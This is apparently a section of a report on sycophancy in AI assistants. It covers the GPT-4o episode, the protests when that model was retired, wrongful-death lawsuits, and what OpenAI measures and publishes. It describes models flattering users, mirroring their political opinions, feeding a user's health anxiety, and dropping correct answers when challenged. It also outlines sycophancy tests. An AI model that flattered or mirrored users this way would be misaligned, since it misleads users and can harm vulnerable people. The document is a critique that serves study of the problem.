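GPT-4o's flattery was easy to spot partly because everyone received it, so people could post examples and see that strangers had been told the same thing. Users who each get agreement with their own opinions have no such shared experience to compare.

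### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and more willing to push back against delusional ideas. Some users still found it too compliant. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, one person with health anxiety complains that GPT-5 supplied statistics about illness without question and made the anxiety worse. Many others objected that GPT-5 was cold, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

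OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'* that a petition to keep the model gathered more than 21,000 signatures. Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* quotes users who threatened to cancel their subscriptions and one who said the model had renewed their will to live.

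The protest was still going in October 2026, when a campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the trained model so that others could run it, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site. On October 23, OpenAI was due to withdraw the earliest version still available to developers.

OpenAI said only about 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o. That suggests a small, devoted group, though the figure understates how many people would have used the model, because free users had lost access six months earlier. Of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025, 0.1% would be 800,000 people.

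Most of these users seem to have missed GPT-4o's companionship more than its agreement with their opinions. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* describes Huiqian Lai's analysis of nearly 1,500 posts from when OpenAI first tried to withdraw the model. In more than a third of the posts, users treated it as more than a tool, and in over a fifth they called it a companion. The protests are therefore better evidence of demand for warmth than of demand for mirrored opinions, although the experiments on warm models suggest that a company may find it hard to make a model warm without also making it mirror opinions to some degree.

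The protests influenced later products. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, according to Futurism's *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model*. Users can now choose a friendly style and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI had promised such choices in April 2025, saying that one default personality couldn't suit 500 million people.

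When its assistant flattered everyone, OpenAI responded partly by offering more personalization. This makes sense if the problem was a tone that many people disliked. It does less to reduce opinion-mirroring, because an assistant better tailored to each user can also match that user's opinions more closely, and fewer users will complain.

OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that becomes tiresome and advice that turns out badly. It would help less with slanted answers about wages, because Ruth is unlikely to find out they were slanted.

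### Pressures against agreement

Lawsuits are the most visible pressure in the other direction. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for weeks before he died. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to the chatbot.

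Besides releasing GPT-5 during this period, OpenAI added reminders to take breaks, alerts for parents and searches for conversations about self-harm. Outside experts agreed that GPT-5 was safer, though psychiatrists who tested it with Common Sense Media found that it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The lawsuits can't explain all of these changes, because some of the safety work began before Raine's parents sued in August.

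Regulators have been slower. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* used the GPT-4o episode to identify areas that may need closer oversight. The FTC's proposal targets deliberate distortion and would be hard to apply here, because OpenAI says it made its assistant sycophantic by mistake.

Business customers should also want accuracy. A firm that uses an assistant to write software or check contracts loses money when the assistant approves a mistake, and the firm can compare products on its own work. But demand for capable models doesn't always reduce sycophancy. OpenAI kept the sycophantic GG version because it was better at mathematics and coding. Customers who choose a model for its skills will accept some flattery unless a rival offers the same skills without it.

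Competition can also push a company back toward making its chatbot agreeable. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That target gives a team a reason to prefer whichever version brings people back, though the memo didn't call for more flattery and the comparison of 54 models found no clear rise in sycophancy over time.

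None of these pressures applies strongly to political mirroring. The lawsuits concern deaths and delusions, which families can document. A user who gets a slanted account of a tax bill has no obvious injury to show a court and may be satisfied with the product.

### What companies measure and what they publish

In May 2025, OpenAI listed thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns as measures in its A/B tests. A spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company also looks at whether people return, because that shows ChatGPT is useful. Return visits do show that people find the product worth using, but not whether they came back for correct answers or flattering ones.

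OpenAI hasn't published the results of the test that HH won, so outsiders can't tell how much better testers liked it or how many more came back. It did release some figures on users' wellbeing after GPT-5 came out. In a sample of conversations, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. A company could reduce both rates without changing how often its assistant agrees with a mistaken user.

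Tests for sycophancy existed well before the GPT-4o update. Anthropic had developed one by 2022, and Sharma and colleagues released theirs in 2023. In their test, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time when a user asked if it was sure of a correct answer. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even if the A/B results were good. This was probably its most important reform, because it lets a bad test result outweigh users' approval.

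Companies describe their safety tests for major models in public reports called system cards. A sycophancy score in one of these reports is little evidence of how much Ruth's assistant mirrors her opinions if testers gave the model no information about the user. Neither of OpenAI's two explanations of the GPT-4o episode includes a sycophancy rate, with memory on or off.

OpenAI is well placed to measure the effect. It could run Princeton CITP's comparison on a large random sample of consenting users, which would give a far more precise estimate, and include the long conversations and personal questions that the Princeton audits left out.
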